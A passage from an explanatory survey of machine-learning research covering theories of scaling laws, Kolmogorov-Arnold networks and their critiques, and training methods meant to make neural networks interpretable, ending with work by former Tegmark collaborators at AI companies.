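The prediction depends on trained models as well as text, because counting every possible context is infeasible. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the models' losses, and different model designs gave consistent values. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the researchers used only the first. The experiments don't address model size, and they cover contexts of a few tens of tokens, while leading models can take in more than 100,000. Simon and colleagues count the work as progress but still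 consider the cause of scaling laws unknown.

The table sets the four explanations side by side.

| Explanation | What determines the exponent | How one ability changes with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | How often predictions call for each skill | It appears once the model gets that far down the list |
| Dimension of the data | How many dimensions the data varies along | It improves gradually |
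| Superposition | The geometry of overlapping directions | It improves gradually as interference falls |
| Language statistics | How correlations and uncertainty decline with distance | It improves as the model can use more context |

More than one of these explanations could be right, because different things can limit a model. Superposition might explain the gains from size while longer usable context explains the gains from data. The quantization model tries to explain both, so evidence about either could count against it. Researchers could test it against superposition by training models of several sizes on texts that differ mainly in how common the rarer skills are. The scaling exponent for model size should change if the quantization model is right, and should stay nearly the same if the models are in strong superposition.

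Showing that skills follow a power law also wouldn't settle whether scaling laws are built from discrete skills. Cagnetta and colleagues report that Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) trained models on artificial data such as random walks on graphs, and that the loss followed a power law even when the data had no obvious power law in it.

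## Are Kolmogorov-Arnold networks more accurate and more readable?

The lab mostly looks for structure in ordinary networks. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, instead proposed a new kind of network, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). They claimed that its error falls faster as it grows and that people can read what it has learned from a diagram. Both claims hold up fairly well on small problems that come from a formula. On images, sound and text, ordinary networks of the same size have usually done better, and a large KAN is hard to read.

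### A network that only adds

In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n.

A function of two variables needs at most ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ, and some need far fewer. For positive numbers, xy = exp(log x + log y), which uses two inner functions (both logarithms) and one outer function (the exponential).

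A KAN turns this formula into a network. An ordinary network, or MLP, has a weight on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function at each neuron. A KAN instead has a trainable curve on each connection, and its nodes only add. The value at node j of the next layer is Σ_i φ_{j,i}(x_i), where x_i is the value at node i of the current layer and φ_{j,i} is the curve on the connection between them. The theorem describes a network with two such layers and 2n + 1 nodes in the middle. Liu and colleagues generalized it to any number of layers of any width. They write a network's shape as a list of node counts, so a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output.

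They trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN to multiply two numbers that could be negative, which rules out logarithms. After they removed the nodes it didn't need, two middle nodes remained, and the network computed

u = x + y,  v = x² + y²,  xy = u²/2 − v/2.

For the inputs 3 and 5, u is 8 and v is 34, so the output is 32 − 17 = 15. All the curves are straight lines or parabolas. An MLP with a standard smooth activation function can only approximate a product, as in the four-neuron construction described earlier.

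### Curves on a grid

Each curve is a spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces joined at grid points. The program stores it as a sum of fixed bumps, each covering a few neighboring grid intervals, with heights c_i that training adjusts:

spline(x) = Σ_i c_i B_i(x).

A curve with G intervals and pieces of degree k has G + k heights. Liu and colleagues normally use cubic pieces (k = 3) and add a fixed smooth function to each curve to make training easier. A KAN with L layers of N nodes therefore has about N²L(G + k) parameters, while an MLP of the same shape has about N²L. For example, with G = 5 and k = 3, a KAN needs 25 curves with eight heights each between two layers of five nodes, or 200 numbers instead of an MLP's 25. A KAN has to be much narrower than an MLP to make up for this, and on the problems in the paper it usually could be.

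A KAN can also become more accurate without gaining any nodes. The researchers train it on a coarse grid, fit a finer spline to each curve, and continue training. They tried this with a [2, 5, 1] KAN on exp(sin(πx) + y²), using 1,000 training examples. The training error dropped after nearly every refinement, but the error on new data was lowest at about 50 intervals and then rose. This KAN has 15 curves, so at 67 intervals it has about as many parameters as training examples, and beyond that it can start to fit quirks of those examples. A [2, 1, 1] KAN, with only three curves, reached a lower error and could use a finer grid.

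### From training to a formula

Of course, a scientist with real data wouldn't know that [2, 1, 1] is the right shape. Liu and colleagues find it by starting too large and cutting down. For the same function, the steps are:

1. Train a [2, 5, 1] KAN with a penalty on the average size of its curves, plus an entropy penalty that favors having a few curves do most of the work. The entropy is 1.39 if four curves are equally large and 0 if only one is active.
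2. Remove each middle node unless both its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve exceed a threshold. Only one node survives.
3. Compare each remaining curve with a library of known functions, allowing it to be shifted and stretched. The three curves match a sine, a square and an exponential.
4. Fix those functions and retrain only the constants. The result is 1.0 exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

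Programs that search for formulas directly, such as AI Feynman, can also solve this problem. Liu and colleagues argue that they tend to either succeed or fail outright, while a KAN gives the user curves to inspect and adjust. A KAN can also represent a curve that has no short formula.

However, a compact network may be hard to recognize as a familiar law. For the relativistic sum of two velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), the researchers built a five-layer KAN by hand, but training found one with only two. Two layers are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u the "rapidity", and Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of it could have discovered it from the network, though that person would have had to recognize the curve the network had learned.

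### How fast should the error fall?

The paper's main theoretical result assumes that the target function is a combination of one-variable curves, each with at least k + 1 continuous derivatives. A KAN of the right shape can then reach an error of at most

C × G^−(k+1).

With cubic pieces, doubling the number of intervals divides this limit by 16, regardless of how many inputs the function has. Under the dimension-based account of scaling laws, the exponent would be only 4/d for d inputs, so with 100 inputs, doubling the number of parameters would reduce the error by less than 3%.

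The result applies only to functions that have smooth curves of this kind. The constant C may also grow with the number of inputs, a question Liu and colleagues left for later.

They tested the prediction on five functions chosen to satisfy the assumption, including one with 100 inputs. KANs of suitable shape improved at close to the predicted rate, while MLPs improved more slowly and soon leveled off. KANs also beat MLPs of the same size on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions, for which nobody knew the right shape. But on 27 equations from the *Feynman Lectures*, the two kinds of network did about equally well on average. The researchers suspect that these equations are too simple for KANs to have an advantage.

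On one differential equation, a KAN's squared error was about 100 times smaller than an MLP's, with about 1% of the parameters. The researchers noted that this comparison may have been unfair to the MLP, because the exact solution was a formula. Their KANs also typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. They considered this an engineering problem that they hadn't tried hard to solve, and advised anyone who needs fast training to use an MLP.

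### Knots and trapped electrons

Liu and colleagues also tested KANs on a real research problem in knot theory. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same when it is bent. A DeepMind team had trained an MLP to predict one of these, the signature, from 17 others, and mathematicians used it to find and prove a new theorem. The MLP had about 300,000 parameters and predicted the signature correctly 78.0% of the time. A [17, 1, 14] KAN with 31 curves, or about 200 parameters, reached 81.6%, and its diagram showed that three of the inputs mattered most.

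The comparison of sizes soon became much less persuasive, because a lab at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues added this result to their paper and called it good news, because scientists might be able to make such discoveries on a laptop. The result also means that the original MLP was far larger than the problem required.

The formulas are a better test of readability. The mathematicians' formula was

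λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²),

where λ, μ_r and μ_i are three of the knot's geometric measurements. It gives the right signature 83.1% of the time. The most accurate KAN formula scored 84.0%, but it combined exponentials with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent, and had more than 20 constants. Nobody would call it an explanation. When the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, they got

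4.76λμ_r / (3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²),

which scores 82.8% and looks much more like the mathematicians' version. It took a human guess about the form of the answer to get there. They also trained 200 KANs to find any relation among the 18 quantities. These turned up three known relations, one of them true by definition, and the paper says plainly that "we have not discovered anything new yet".

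The physics example concerns materials in which electrons either spread out or stay trapped. In one theoretical model, the boundary between these cases is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. A KAN restricted to straight lines and parabolas produced a formula that classified 99.0% of cases correctly, compared with 99.2% for the exact one. Without its four smallest variable terms, it reads

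21.06αE + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

Dividing by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0, which has the right form but somewhat inaccurate constants. In a more complicated model, the automatically generated formula was again long, and simplifying it took several human guesses.

### What KAN 2.0 added

The successor paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), starts from the premise that a scientist and a KAN have to work together, and it introduces tools for this. One is a multiplication node, which lets the network multiply x by y directly. Without it, a KAN trained on xy in this paper used yet another identity, [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, which the paper describes as far from obvious in the diagram. Another tool converts a known formula into a KAN, so that training can start from existing theory and correct it.

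Starting a KAN from known theory helped in some cases and hurt in others. The researchers generated data from the law for a rubber-like material, then started a KAN from the simpler law for small deformations. For one component of the stress, they guessed that a certain determinant mattered and added it as an input, and the KAN recovered the correct formula. For another component, the KAN stayed close to the simpler law, with an error of 0.007, while a KAN with a random start found the correct formula, with an error of 6 × 10⁻⁹.

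In another experiment, the networks had to find a change of coordinates that simplifies the description of a black hole. An MLP reached an error of 10⁻⁸, but a KAN got stuck at 10⁻³. It had learned the correct curve on one side of a point and its negative on the other. Each piece is valid on its own, but the two don't join. About one in three random starts avoided this problem. When the researchers had a KAN copy the MLP's solution and then refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, the error fell to 10⁻¹⁵.

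Matching curves to formulas can also go wrong. For a particle moving close to the speed of light, the software ranked x^(1/2) slightly above the correct x^(−1/2), because the wrong formula fitted the imperfect curve better. A physicist could reject x^(1/2), since the particle's energy has to grow without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Someone working on an unfamiliar problem might not know enough to rule out the wrong formula.

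Faster code cut the time for 100 training steps of one KAN from a day to 20 seconds on the same kind of processor, though KANs remained slower than MLPs. The paper also acknowledges that as a KAN grows, people lose track of how the curves combine, even if they can read each one. Some of the readability doesn't come from the KAN design, since a tool for finding how variables group together also recovered the right structure from well-trained MLPs.

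### Is the theorem irrelevant?

Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio had rejected the theorem as a basis for neural networks in 1989, in a paper subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant". According to Liu and colleagues, the problem is that the theorem's one-variable functions can be so rough, even fractal, that a network may be unable to learn them.

Liu and colleagues answer that they don't depend on the theorem's two-layer form. For example,

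exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

needs only smooth curves if the network has three layers, but may have no smooth version with two. On a very similar function, their three-layer KAN did much better than a two-layer one. They also expect most functions in science to be smooth and to have simple parts, much as Tegmark had argued in 2016 to explain why deep learning works. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the theorem's guarantee. Nobody has shown that every function has a smooth version with more layers, so the case for KANs rests on experiments and on that expectation about science.

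Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, worked out what happens without it. They considered all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n stay within a fixed limit. To approximate every such function with error ε, a spline KAN needs at least

c × (ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

parameters, where c and ε₀ don't depend on d. If n is 2 and ε is a sixteenth of ε₀, this is c × 2^(d/2), so every two additional inputs double the minimum. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged that no method can escape this kind of growth for functions in general. Ni and colleagues add that MLPs can escape it too when the target has simple parts and the network's connections match them, which other researchers had shown years before KANs. The fast scaling therefore comes from the target more than from the KAN.

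### Rewriting a KAN as an ordinary network

Any spline is a sum of pieces that are zero up to a grid point and then follow a power of the distance from it. With straight-line pieces, a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2 is

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

At x = 1.5, this gives 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5. Each term is one neuron of a standard MLP. For cubic splines, the neurons cube their output, and the same method converts a whole KAN, layer by layer, into an MLP that computes exactly the same function. Ni and colleagues did this for four of the five functions in the original scaling test, using KANs they had built from the known formulas. The MLPs matched the KANs' errors without any training.

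The MLP's parameter count can grow roughly as the square of the KAN's if one counts every possible connection, although most of those parameters are zero. The conversion also shows only that an MLP with those weights exists, and training may not find them. Liu and colleagues would probably accept the conversion, since they describe KANs as "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs". But if a KAN is an MLP with unusual activation functions, then, as Liu and colleagues themselves suggested, its advantage might come from the curves alone, and putting them on the connections might not matter.

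### Comparisons at equal size

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, tested this as part of a comparison of small KANs and MLPs trained on 28 datasets. They compared the networks at equal numbers of parameters, then at equal amounts of computation. The table gives the results for equal parameters.

| Kind of task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, 1 about equal |
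| Images | 8 | MLP ahead on all |
| Sound | 2 | MLP ahead on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP ahead on 1, no clear difference on the other |
| Fitting formulas | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 |

Equal computation is a harder standard for KANs, because evaluating a spline takes many steps. By Yu and colleagues' formula, a cubic curve with five intervals takes about 262 arithmetic operations, while an ordinary connection takes two. When the researchers matched computation, the KANs' advantage on formulas mostly disappeared. The KANs did better on two datasets, worse on one and about the same on the rest.

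Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline activation functions. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula, and on other tasks it made little difference whether each connection had its own spline or all connections from an input shared one. So KANs' accuracy seems to come from the learned curves. Having a separate curve on each connection may still make a network more readable, because a curve of one variable is easier to name.

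Researchers also disputed whether KANs forget less than MLPs when trained on new data. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on five peaks of a curve, one after another. It kept the earlier peaks while an MLP lost them, because new data changed only the nearby part of the spline. They warned that this might not carry over to realistic problems with many inputs. Yu and colleagues trained networks to recognize the digits 0–2, then 3–5, then 6–9. At about 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0% accuracy on each of the first two groups and 95% on the last, while the MLP ended with 74%, 65% and 88%. The KAN probably forgot the earlier digits because all digits share the same pixel values, so training on new ones changed the same parts of the same splines.

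Ni and colleagues report that Khemraj Shukla and colleagues (2024) found spline KANs less accurate and less efficient than MLPs on the differential equations they tested, although such equations should suit KANs better than digits do. The performance of KANs that used other polynomials in place of splines depended heavily on the random initialization and the degree of the polynomial.

Ni and colleagues' own experiments help explain why the results vary so much. KANs had a large advantage over MLPs on functions that treat their inputs separately, such as x² + y². The advantage was much smaller on functions that mix their inputs, such as (x + y)², which adds them before squaring. On these mixed functions, MLPs often did better when the networks had few parameters, but KANs did better on some of them when the networks had many parameters.

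On handwritten digits, an MLP with at most 5,000 parameters reached 87.5% accuracy, while a KAN reached 54.8%. At 500,000 parameters, the gap was about one percentage point. The researchers also gave the training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. At the larger size, the MLP memorized all of them and the KAN got 19.4% right. Failing to memorize random labels is a minor fault, but the KAN was also less accurate on the real ones.

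*KAN 2.0*, released after the comparison by Yu and colleagues, mentions the debate and concedes that KANs need further development to surpass the best existing models. By then the focus had shifted to interactive tools for scientists, even if that meant losing some speed.

### Where KANs are used now

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 don't show that either KANs or MLPs are better in general. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate than MLPs on nine of 12 classification datasets, contrary to the earlier results on general machine learning. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. Evidently, the usual complaint that KANs train slowly doesn't apply when the KAN can be small enough.

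*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) shows that a comparison can depend on how the networks are set up and trained. The networks searched for the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a field. The KAN's energy was 0.0009 lower than that of an MLP with default settings. Against an MLP with a better activation function and learning rate, the difference was less than 0.0001, and which network did better depended on whether the researchers limited the passes through the data or the seconds of training. They still recommend KANs as the safer default for this problem, because KANs tended to succeed more often in the same number of passes, though not in the same amount of time.

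Some of the speed problem may come from splines and current software. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a variant that stores functions of several variables in tables. When trained to imitate large random networks with 32 inputs, the variant needed up to six times fewer operations than MLPs for the same accuracy. Very fine grids remained a problem, and the researchers suspect that they make KANs hard to train.

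Most reported uses of KANs are in science and engineering. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites a model of battery temperature and applications in quantum chemistry. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites studies of satellite images and medical scans. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites one study on detecting intrusions into networks of connected devices and another on KANs that compute with light. The cited works are research papers, so they are better evidence of wide interest than of routine use.

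Liu and colleagues had also suggested putting KANs into transformers in place of the MLPs, which hold most of a language model's parameters. No leading large language model is publicly known to do this. Alves and Vicente tried it in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), using a model with six layers and 10 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical chatbot. Even that model had 884,736 curves, so looking at each one for a minute would take a person more than 600 days without a break.

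## Can training make ordinary networks readable?

The design of KANs is meant to make them readable. Tegmark's group has also tried keeping the ordinary network design and changing only the training, first by penalizing long connections and later by changing how a network turns its last activations into probabilities. Both changes made small networks much tidier. Researchers elsewhere have since applied related ideas to models with 8 billion parameters, but nobody has yet made a whole language model readable this way.

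### Charging for wiring

You can shuffle the neurons in an ordinary layer, keeping their connections attached, without changing the function the network computes. Training therefore doesn't favor placing neurons that work together side by side. In a brain, long connections use energy and take up space. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) similarly penalized long connections in artificial networks, and called the method brain-inspired modular training.

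They give every neuron a position, usually on a flat page with one row per layer. Training then minimizes

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ |w| × d,

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the price of wiring. (They charge for each neuron's constant term too.) The length is the spacing between the rows plus A times the sideways distance. With A = 0 all connections between layers are equally long, and the penalty is the standard one on absolute values, which favors few connections but doesn't care where they run.

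The program also swaps neurons to shorten their connections without changing the network's outputs. Suppose the rows are 1 apart and A is 1. Hidden neuron P sits at position 0, but both its connections lead to position 3, with weights of 2 and 1. Hidden neuron Q sits at position 3, and both its connections lead to position 0, with weights of 1 and 1. Each connection has length 4, so the wiring penalty is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) × 4 = 20. If P and Q trade places and keep their connections, every length falls to 1 and the penalty falls to 5.

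Gradient descent would have trouble finding this improvement because it changes weights a little at a time. Halfway along a straight path between the two arrangements, both hidden neurons would have identical weights. The outputs could then depend on only one combination of the two inputs, and the prediction loss would probably be high. A swap skips the points in between. Trying every order would take far too long, so every 200 steps the program considers only the neurons with the largest total weights and makes the best swap for each.

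The idea of a connection cost came from work on evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of tiny networks and found that modules evolve when connections are penalized. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that the same penalty also produces hierarchies of modules, and that the resulting networks perform better and adapt faster. Liu, Gan and Tegmark applied the idea to networks trained by gradient descent and added the swaps.

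### What the networks looked like

When networks were trained on formulas, their wiring often matched the formula's structure. When one output depended only on x₁ and x₃ and another only on x₂ and x₄, the network split into two separate parts. For the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

With so few connections left, the researchers could write out what the network computed. For x², one network used

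−1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), with σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

This gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the correct value is 1 in both cases. It is short, but someone who didn't already know the target might not recognize it as an approximation of x².

On addition modulo 59, the diagram looked like a tree with three roots. Two represented the numbers on circles and the third on a bow tie. Removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The network probably needs its circles together to single out an answer, as in the earlier work on this task. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, but losing one of three usually correct voters would do little harm.

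The permutation task shows that a tidy picture of a network can mislead. The network combined rearrangements of four objects using exactly nine active input neurons, and mathematicians can describe each rearrangement with a 3-by-3 table, which also has nine entries. This might suggest that the network had learned the tables, but the researchers' best linear formula for converting the tables into the neurons' values left 56% of the values' squared size unexplained.

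They also tried a small transformer that is given one example of a rule, such as 2 → 6, and has to apply it to a new number. The active neurons were easy to spot, but pairs of them encoded the multiplier (here 3) nonlinearly, and no single neuron held it. For handwritten digits, they arranged the neurons in three dimensions. The network dropped the blank pixels at the edges, and the swaps put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other.

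Accuracy stayed at 100% on both arithmetic tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on digits, a one-third increase in errors. The loss rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11 on three sets of formulas and by about 2.5 on the transformer task, though it remained small. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less.

### Modules for cognitive tasks

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the method to recurrent networks that learned 20 simple tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share parts, so a network can reuse the same neurons for several of them. The researchers placed 400 neurons on a square grid, and about 100 of them ended up mattering. They grouped the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task.

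Neurons in the same group were mostly close together. To test whether this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the important neurons' positions 10,000 times and counted how many had no neighbor from their own group. The trained network had far fewer of these isolated neurons than the shuffled versions. Networks trained with no penalty, or with the standard penalty on weights, looked no different from shuffled ones. The result held on a harder set of 84 tasks.

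So the modules matched functions in the sense that neighboring neurons were active in similar tasks. The natural next test would be to remove one module and see which tasks fail, but the paper reports no such experiment. The method also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than the standard penalty when the neurons sat on a square grid, but only about as well when they sat on a line.

### Measuring distance instead of size

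The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights wᵢ for each possible answer. Ordinarily it multiplies these by the activations x, adds up the products and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with exponentials. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, use the distance dᵢ between wᵢ and x instead:

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ).

If two answers are at distances 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 75% with n = 1 and 90% with n = 2. For a language model, the group used n = 28, which gives the nearer answer 94% even when the distances are 1 and 1.1.

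The harmonic loss reaches zero at finite weights, when x equals the right wᵢ, whereas a network can keep lowering the ordinary loss by enlarging its weights. Each wᵢ also becomes a typical example of its class. In a one-layer network for handwritten digits, the weights looked like pictures of the digits, and accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.50% for the ordinary loss.

One of the paper's toy examples is less convincing. It has five classes, with one point in the middle of the other four, and the ordinary rule fails because every score at the center is zero. But adding a constant to each class's score, as many ordinary networks do, would solve that problem too.

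The results on small algorithmic tasks are stronger. On addition modulo 31, harmonic networks without attention almost always arranged the numbers in a clean circle, and they generalized with much less delay. Ordinary networks often failed to generalize without weight decay. Harmonic transformers formed circles about as often as ordinary ones, but with less clutter in other directions.

Baek and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small, with 128 million parameters, both ways. The harmonic version, trained at ten times the learning rate, ended with a slightly lower loss (3.146 against 3.159). They then checked whether pairs such as jump–jumped and win–won form parallelograms. The harmonic version did better on all 12 relations tested, but the test covered only two of the 768 dimensions and only the words' stored vectors, not how the model uses them. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean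 Distance Layers* (2026) tries other measures of distance and describes research on the method so far as limited in scope.

### Language models with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a blunter approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

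For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

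Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. When the researchers tested the complete model on long lists, it made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had built into the test is much better evidence for the explanation than a neat diagram.

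### Is a tidy diagram an explanation?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits and then looked for ways they could be misleading. In one test, the model was supposed to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit that got over 95% of these right, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the real task.

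Some nodes also did different things in the circuit than in the complete model. And circuits that passed the test sometimes generalized wrongly. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name gives the right answer. Many of the circuits used this shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The complete model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone.

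Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training itself. The experiments also set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would then need about 100 nodes. Unfaithful circuits can also arise outside sparse models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that these transcoders, another popular tool for drawing circuits, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same answers.

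In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 0.0003 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 0.0001.

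In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably predicted when they matter on new text. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such rule, and the rules don't explain what a weight does. The true share may be higher, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens.

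### How far the methods have scaled

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they doubt that the method will ever produce a leading model. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described scaling such models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

Starting from a finished model takes less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with a penalty on attention links, while holding the loss close to its original level. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of its links. In GPT-2, a simple copying task took nine attention heads instead of 61. The method leaves the MLPs as dense as before, and Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete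 explanations.

The largest model here is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has an extra layer of named concepts just before its output, and the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. In smaller models, the penalty for adding this layer didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computation. However, the transformer that computes the concepts is still opaque, and a concept labeled "sports" could also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

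| Method | Largest scale | What became simpler | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired modular training | Small networks on a laptop | Visible modules | Up to 11 times the loss on formulas |
| Harmonic loss | 128 million parameters | Circles and parallelograms | No loss of accuracy on GPT-2's training task |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100–1,000 times the computation |
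| Sparse attention after training | 7 billion parameters | 5–97 times fewer attention links per circuit | Loss of about 2.29 instead of 2.25 |
| Concept layer | 8 billion parameters | Last step before the output | Scores within about 10% of models trained with 2–16 times the computation |

No developer is publicly known to use any of these methods to make a leading deployed model readable. Gao and colleagues suggest getting around this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark's type and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other type of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The ordinary model in both tests had only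 four layers.

leogao announced the work in the post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In a comment, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that descriptions based on the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They use those neurons to trace circuits without retraining the model.

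## What former students and co-authors took to AI companies

Three of the researchers who looked for maps, circles and helices in neural networks with Tegmark now work at AI companies. Wes Gurnee and Subhash Kantamneni are at Anthropic, and Josh Engels is at Google DeepMind. Engels and Kantamneni were members of Tegmark's group, while Gurnee was a co-author from another part of MIT.

Engels has moved furthest from the lab's program. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists his current work in its profile *Joshua Engels (Josh)* as alignment stress testing and the science of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for judging methods by their usefulness, and has helped develop probes for practical use on Google's Gemini models. Such a probe only has to be accurate, so it can be useful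 even if nobody knows how the model computes the information the probe detects.

Gurnee and Kantamneni have stayed closer to the search for simple structure. With 14 others at Anthropic, they report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) that Claude's multi-step reasoning depends on a small set of directions, each tied to one word.

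### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The idea comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory pictures the brain as many specialized systems working in parallel, mostly without awareness, plus a small shared channel that all of them can read. A person can report what is in the channel, hold it in mind on purpose and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model has anything that plays the same role. (They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.)

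Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation at one position would change the final-layer activations there and at every later position. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

The method multiplies an activation by J_ℓ, then converts the result into token scores as the model does after its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The same calculation gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer.

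Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it can miss information that a network uses. In the distance network described earlier, a small increase in x₁ raises the output if x₁ is the larger input and lowers it if x₁ is the smaller one. If both cases are equally common, the average effect is zero, even though the output depends on x₁ every time. Increasing h₁ or h₂ always raises the output, so the lens would pick out h₁ and h₂ and ignore the raw inputs. This is roughly the intention, since the lens is meant to keep only what affects the output in the same way across contexts.

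The average can also be noisy because some positions contribute effects that corrupt it, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates*. They sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a separate Jacobian to each, and combined the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discarded the bad clusters. In their tests, this and a few other changes revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

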